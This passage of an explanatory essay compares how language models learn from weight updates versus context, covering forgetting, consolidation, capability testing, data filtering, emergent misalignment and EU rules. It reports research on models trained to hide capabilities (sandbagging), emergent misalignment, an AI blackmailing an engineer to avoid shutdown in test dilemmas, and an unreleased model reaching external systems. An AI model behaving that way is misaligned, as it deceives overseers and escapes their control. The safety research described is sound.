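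At the price in the earlier example, the tokens saved in one household game would have cost slightly less than one cent, so an agent would have to play a great many games for the saving to matter. For a small model running on someone's own computer, speed and the higher success rate are probably better reasons to train.

Not everything moved into the weights. When Xie, Wang and colleagues trained a module for WebShop without the tracker's list, its success rate was 61.2% instead of 76.8%. The list was a hand-built part of the harness, and with a version written by GPT-5.4, the success rate was only 65.8%. A new kind of job also requires a new module and new demonstrations. In a smaller test on WebShop, the success rate after imitation rose from 16% with 25 demonstrations to 57% with 1,000, so a few examples would not have been enough.

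### Why new training damages old skills

Keeping a separate module for each job also protects the agent's other abilities. Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new, has been a problem for neural networks for more than 35 years. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, it is as inevitable in large language models as it was in the first small networks.

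A model with two weights can show how training on a new task damages performance on an old one. Suppose the model outputs $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Its old task is to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1), which it does with both weights at 1. Its new task is to answer 3 when the input is (1, 0). Since $x_2$ is zero, gradient steps on the new task change only $w_1$, which rises to 3. The model now answers 4 on the old task instead of 2.

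Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, so the model had enough capacity. But the loss on the new task does not include the error on the old one, so training did not lower $w_2$. Mixing in old examples during training would fix this, if the developer still has them and has enough compute for the extra training.

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including an earlier one of their own. One likely explanation is that imitation forces a model to adopt the demonstrator's way of answering, while reinforcement learning reinforces any answer that earns the reward.

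Suppose a model answers a question correctly in everyday words 50% of the time, correctly in textbook words 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Training it to imitate a demonstration in textbook words pushes it towards always using that wording. Reinforcement learning can reach a perfect score just by removing the wrong answers, which leaves the everyday wording at 98% and the textbook wording at 2%. The KL divergence from the original model is $\log_2(1/0.01)$, or 6.6 bits, if the model always uses the textbook wording, and $\log_2(1/0.51)$, or 1.0 bit, if it only stops giving wrong answers. A smaller change in behaviour is less likely to disturb other skills.

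Self-distillation provides evidence for this explanation, because it is on-policy but uses no explicit reward. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, then tool use, then medical questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model got worse at each skill once it started learning the next, but with self-distillation it kept the earlier skills as it learned new ones.

A method can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so the researchers plotted accuracy on each new task against the average score on six general tests. Self-distillation did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures for all three skills, though it still caused some forgetting.

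A theoretical analysis, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), finds little difference between self-distillation and imitation when a model learns a single task. This would mean that self-distillation's advantage arises when a model learns several tasks in sequence, but it does not explain why Shenfeld and colleagues also found gains of 4 and 7 points on a single task. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method trains the student to match the teacher's behaviour fully, which favours learning the new task over preserving the old model.

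### Consolidating memories during "sleep"

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a system that alternates between taking in new material and consolidating it. The system builds on work described in *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025). In a standard transformer, the context changes with every token and the weights never change in use. The new system adds feed-forward blocks that update at different rates between these extremes, so one block might change every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000.

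Before a fast block updates and may lose what it held, the system goes through a consolidation phase that Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues call sleep.

1. It computes the fast block's new weights without applying them yet.
2. It adds a small set of fresh weights to the next, slower block.
3. The teacher is the model as it was. The student has the fast block's new weights and the fresh weights in the slower block. Training changes only the fresh weights until the student behaves like the teacher.
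4. The system applies the update to the fast block and clears any temporary weights that earlier sleep phases added there.

The old weights in the slower block stay frozen, so new knowledge does not overwrite them, but the block needs more capacity after each sleep phase.

A second phase, called "dreaming", extends SEAL. The model writes training texts based on recent material, while some unrelated parts of the network are switched on at random to encourage new combinations. The system keeps the texts that would change the weights most and a few random ones, then rewards those that improve a fine-tuned copy of the model.

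| Method | Correct answers after one passage | Correct answers after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Consolidation and dreaming | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Consolidation without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

On these questions, most of the gain came from dreaming. The full system scored only two or three points higher than SEAL, which its dreaming phase builds on. Consolidation alone also produced modest gains in mathematics. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.4% for GRPO, but the gain was less than one point on the 2025 problems.

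The strongest evidence for consolidation comes from a test with two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, that were absent from the models' pre-training. With one language at a time, the sleeping models translated at least as well as a model that used only its context. When the models had to learn both languages in sequence, the context-only model's scores dropped sharply, almost to their level without any lessons. The model with the most consolidation stages scored nearly as well as it had with one language. Ordinary fine-tuning scored below the context-only model on at least one of the languages.

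### Reading a long document by training on it

Test-time training moves information from the context into the weights while the model is still working. The main motive is to reduce the computation that attention requires. Each new token attends to every earlier one, so NVIDIA estimates that processing the 10-millionth token takes a million times as long as processing the 10th. Total computation therefore grows roughly with the square of a document's length. More efficient forms of attention use a constant amount of computation per token, but they lose information that would help with later predictions.

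A model can instead take gradient steps on the document as it reads, for example by predicting each next token and correcting its errors. As with RoboTTT's recordings, the changed weights hold a compressed record of the document, and the computation per token stays constant. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) likewise describes models that update their core memory while running.

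The compression can lose details. A model with full attention can look up one serial number in a long manual, while a fixed set of weights may retain the manual's general content but not the number. A sensible design might use full attention for recent text and updated weights for everything before it.

Test-time training can also help with short examples that a model cannot learn from in context. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues tested a model with about a billion weights on ARC puzzles, in which a few examples show how to transform a grid. The model solved none of the puzzles when the examples were only in its prompt, and 10% with test-time training. SEAL reached 72.5% and the sleep system 80%, so the choice of training material mattered much more than simply taking gradient steps. The test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had removed those that standard methods could not solve.

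### Does learning on the job require new weights?

People disagree about whether AI systems need lasting changes to their weights to learn a job the way an employee does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that they do, after spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. His human editors improved over months by noticing small things, while the models started from the same level every time.

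He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then sending them away and giving the next student written advice. No student would learn to play this way, however good the advice became. He expects summaries of experience to fail for the same reason, especially outside software engineering, where less of the work is written down. Even in programming, he found that Claude Code undid a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session had left out why the change was made.

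The evidence in earlier sections supports Patel on skills like playing an instrument. In mathematics, written lessons added far less than training did in similar models, and demonstrations in the prompt did not reliably teach robots to insert a peg. His editing example is weaker. He reports that a model's suggestions improved within a session once he had rewritten some of its paragraphs, so the model could evidently learn his taste from context. The problem was that it lost what it had learned when the session ended, and better records might fix that.

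Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the essay that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcasting tasks. He thinks such training differs from human learning in degree, with current models worse than humans at judging their own work and learning less from each attempt.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue more generally in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no amount of earlier training can cover it. They say an agent can only have rough approximations of the world and has to keep adjusting them to the part it is in. Sutton complains that language models' weights "never change."

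Javed accepts that context can hold information about the current situation, but he thinks the weights must still change. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. A note explaining the problem would not give them that skill.

This is a good argument for changing the weights when an old skill stops working, but it does not show that the change has to be continuous. A company could collect experience and then update its model in one batch, as Javed says the makers of the programming tool Cursor do with data from many users. He objects that pooled training is an inefficient way to teach one person's model something specific. Small modules like those of Xie, Wang and colleagues could partly solve this problem, since each is less than a gigabyte and leaves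 the shared model unchanged.

In *Richard Sutton*, an earlier interview by Patel, Sutton said that language models make no changes when something unexpected happens. Patel answered that a model solving a problem can notice that its approach is wrong and try another. Sutton's statement is true of the weights but not of behaviour. GPT-6 Astra succeeded far more often at controlling a real robot when its context contained a record of its earlier actions.

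*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues for weight changes with a thought experiment in which a model has a difficult textbook full of unfamiliar concepts in its context. The model runs once through its layers to write each token. Its weights do not change between tokens, so it processes the textbook "with fresh eyes" every time and has only that one run to make sense of it.

This probably goes too far. The model keeps the keys and values it computed for earlier tokens, and it can write a simpler explanation and build on that. Still, mastering one chapter changes how a human student thinks when reading the next, while the model has to work through notes. The low scores on CL-bench's invented mathematics are consistent with this difficulty, though the models tested are now old.

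Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the other view when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. He described in-context learning as somewhat weaker and more short-term than human learning on the job. But a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and models start with far broader knowledge than any new employee. Amodei thought these two together "may just be enough" for systems that could do most intellectual work at the level of the best people, though he was not sure.

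Amodei's best example is programming. A new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context and start work. Patel objected that code is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already written down. He added that people report worse results with very long contexts. Amodei replied that this can happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with longer ones. He considers longer contexts an engineering problem rather than a research problem.

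The size of the context limits how much material a model can learn from in the prompt. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of useful text a day, a million tokens hold about 33 days of work, and six months (about 125 working days) require 3.75 million. A context that large may be feasible for text, but video would fill it much faster. A larger window also does not guarantee that the model uses everything in it. The test with Manchu and Kalamang suggests that learning from context can break down as material accumulates, although it used research models rather than the strongest commercial ones.

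*When Memories Get Good* argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. One reason it gives is that training on a day's experience currently either causes forgetting or changes very little. The results of Shenfeld and colleagues weaken that reason, because their model learned three skills in a row without losing the earlier ones. But learning three skills in the laboratory is a much smaller test than months of varied work.

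The two sides are closer on what will happen next. Amodei said that Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job, and that it had a good chance of succeeding within one or two years. In a 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does. In a later essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected early versions of such AI within a year, and then another five to ten years of progress before they match people.

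The two routes may also help each other. Stephanie Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, presented tests of the idea that a model good at learning from context should forget less when it trains. Such a model can infer its task from the context, so training could change only the weights that matter for that task.

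## Does the route matter for testing and limiting what a model can do?

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone do serious harm. The test covers one set of weights, with the prompts and tools the testers tried. After release, users add their own documents, demonstrations and notes, and if the developer has published the weights, users can change those too.

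Adding one document to a model's context can let it do tasks it otherwise fails. In a test of customer support for a telecoms company, GPT-4.1 completed 34.2% of the tasks on its own and 51.8% with a manual of procedures in its context, according to *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026). With the manual, it completed 53% of the tasks that it had failed in all four attempts without it. Testers who didn't have the manual might have concluded that the model couldn't do those tasks.

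Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompts being used, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. If the task is translating French words, a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary doesn't count as reasonable, because it supplies the capability. This definition is useful for describing a model, but people testing for possible harm also have to consider users who put that kind of information in the prompt themselves.

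### The same capability with prompting and with training

Prompting can also fail to reveal capabilities that the weights already contain. Greenblatt and colleagues hid capabilities in models with about 7 billion weights by training them to do well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds, sometimes including those hidden behind a different password.

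Fine-tuning recovered less when the demonstrations were often wrong, which could be a problem if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. Fine-tuning also doesn't measure what tools or a better harness would add. These locks were artificial, so a model that underperformed for other reasons might be harder to unlock. Even so, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely used way to bring out hidden capabilities.

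OpenAI used both routes in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a model with public weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version answered and scored above the human experts' baseline of 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals, which was the main effect of changing the weights, and from letting the model browse the web, which supplied information through the context.

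In hacking, the released model never refused the test tasks, and further training made no clear difference. Other methods, including imitation of successful attempts, added at most four percentage points. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. But Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple harnesses, and they acknowledge that more elaborate ones have helped in other studies. They also tested a 2025 model, so their results are weak evidence of how much fine-tuning would add to a current one.

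### What developers' frameworks require

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) quotes the principle behind this exercise, that tests of an open model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including by fine-tuning. The company's Preparedness Framework, its main set of rules for severe risks, treats the result of any one-time attempt to bring out a capability as a lower bound on what the model can do, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This is sensible, because a model that fails a test might still succeed with another prompt or more training.

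These rules are changing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August the company was preparing another version, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), updated to version 3.4 in July, provides for risk reports and external review.

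A framework can also mention later additions to a model without explaining how its tests account for them. One developer committed to testing its models with the tools and surrounding software that an attacker might use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that developer's framework 25% on this criterion and recommended more detail.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the weights

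A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training, rather than test for it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version put back documents that a small classifier judged harmless in the last phase of training. The researchers measured the effect by asking the models questions about related but fairly harmless biology.

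On the harder form of this test, where the model did not see the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, while earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, but they expect good training text to be hard to obtain.

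Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, but the models could still use them when they appeared in the prompt. When the researchers put a summary of a scientific paper in the prompt and asked a question that the summary answered, the filtered models did well. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) likewise found that models gave harmful answers most often when a retrieved document contained the harmful information.

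A second safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. This did stop models from using the passage. But fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text soon undid circuit breaking, though it did not change the effect of filtering. The two methods therefore work better together. No combination resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

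O'Brien and colleagues conclude that developers need several layers of protection, and that open models may also need monitoring and other measures outside the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers could store sensitive material in a separate database and let the model search it only for trusted users. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related method that isolates sensitive knowledge in parts of the network the developer can switch on or off.

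One objection is that a user who can find hazardous text for the model could read it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the model probably adds little in that case. But the model could still explain the text to someone who wouldn't otherwise understand it, and their multiple-choice questions don't measure this.

Reducing hazardous text in the training data may not be enough to limit what a model can do. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues still found that the model's biology scores were about what they would have expected without the cut.

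### How bad conduct spreads

Filtering training data seems to work better for limiting what a model knows than for changing how it behaves. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suspect that a model needs precise knowledge to answer a scientific question, but not to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

Bad conduct can also spread from one narrow topic to many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues found that narrow examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights.

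Two later studies used the same collections of bad advice, one for fine-tuning and the other in the prompt. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used fine-tuning to make a very small change to one layer of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad advice in its prompt, either as examples of an assistant's answers or as documents to consult.

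| Route | Model | Misaligned answers, financial advice | Misaligned answers, sports advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Qwen, 14 billion weights | 21.5% | 9.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 30% | About 32% |
| Same text as documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The models and test questions differ, so the table does not show that prompting is the more dangerous route. The effect of prompting also depends heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues found a weaker effect in Grok 4.1 and none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

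The last two rows are a fairer comparison, since only the presentation changed. An example prompts the model to continue in the same way, while a document only provides information. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to continue in the style of the financial documents, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%. The same kind of instruction had no such effect when the documents gave safe advice, so the increase required both the harmful text and the instruction to continue it. A system message telling Gemini to treat the text as untrusted evidence brought the rate back to zero, though the researchers did not test attacks designed to bypass that message.

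*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared both routes on the same four models, which had 27 to 32 billion weights. Another model scored the models' answers to ordinary chat prompts from 0 for harmless to 100 for evil. The average score was 27.7 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 17.5 with eight examples of openly evil answers in the prompt. The models therefore did not receive the same information by both routes.

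The fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that resembled their training data, as measured by the original model's internal vectors. The prompted models did not show this pattern, and Li and colleagues conclude that the two routes cause different kinds of misbehaviour. But they appear to have measured resemblance to the insecure code in both cases, and the prompted models had never seen that code, so there was little reason to expect the pattern in them. The finding is more useful for testing fine-tuned models, because it suggests which prompts to try first.

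It is less clear why the effects of narrow training spread at all. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that a model can learn to misbehave on only one topic, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. Surveyed experts had failed to predict this spread.

### How far trained-in values carry over

Developers want good conduct to spread in the same way, from the situations in training to ones nobody anticipated. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas such as one in which an AI agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct on three such tests.

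| Further training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same situations, with answers that reason about ethics | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The last method's examples looked much less like the tests, yet it used 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the method above it. Answer quality mattered a lot. Misconduct was 19% when the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

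The researchers generated the answers that reasoned about ethics by giving the model extra instructions, which they removed before training. This is a form of context distillation.

Training on near copies of the tests reduced misconduct on the tests but not in separate automated audits. This is a poor outcome for safety testing because the model looks safer than it is. Advice training improved results on both the tests and the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's values, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from training on such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

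Even trained-in values can depend on context. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and cannot rule out serious misconduct in others.

### Inspecting a change and undoing it

Someone can open a skill file, find a bad instruction and delete it. Reading the file is not a complete check, because the same advice did almost no harm when Gemini was given it as a document but was harmful when given as an example. A reviewer needs to know how the harness will present a file as well as what it contains. Deleting the file also does not undo actions an agent has already taken, or remove what a model has learned from training on it.

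A weight change is much harder to read, even one as small as GEN-1.5's after ten gradient steps. Researchers can look for a direction in a model's internal vectors that is associated with bad conduct and then remove it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, and it gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction they found in that model cut the rate to 1.3%, but when they instead used a direction from a version trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%.

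More training can also suppress bad behaviour, but the password experiments show that a model can retain an ability it no longer displays. Reloading a saved copy of the old weights is more reliable. It reverses the whole change, even if nobody understands that change, but it also removes anything useful the model learned in the same training. It works only on copies the developer controls, and nobody can recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

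### Fine-tuning and prompting under EU guidance

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines, which count fine-tuning as a possible modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the company becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

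Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and its duties are then limited to the modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The threshold does not apply to the original developer. If that developer fine-tunes its own model, the result is legally still the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

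Few fine-tuning runs will reach this threshold. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion. For a model of fixed size, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the attack used less than 0.06% of the original training compute. Reaching a third of that compute would have required about 183 billion tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

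The amount of computation used to modify a model is also only a rough guide to what the modification does. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge report cases in which fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities. In the password experiments, one demonstration could be enough to bring back a hidden skill.

A prompt, a retrieved document or a skill file uses no training compute. A company that adapts a model only through its context should therefore not become a provider of the model under the Commission's test, however much the adaptation changes what the model can do. This is an inference from how the Commission set the threshold, and the company may still have other duties.
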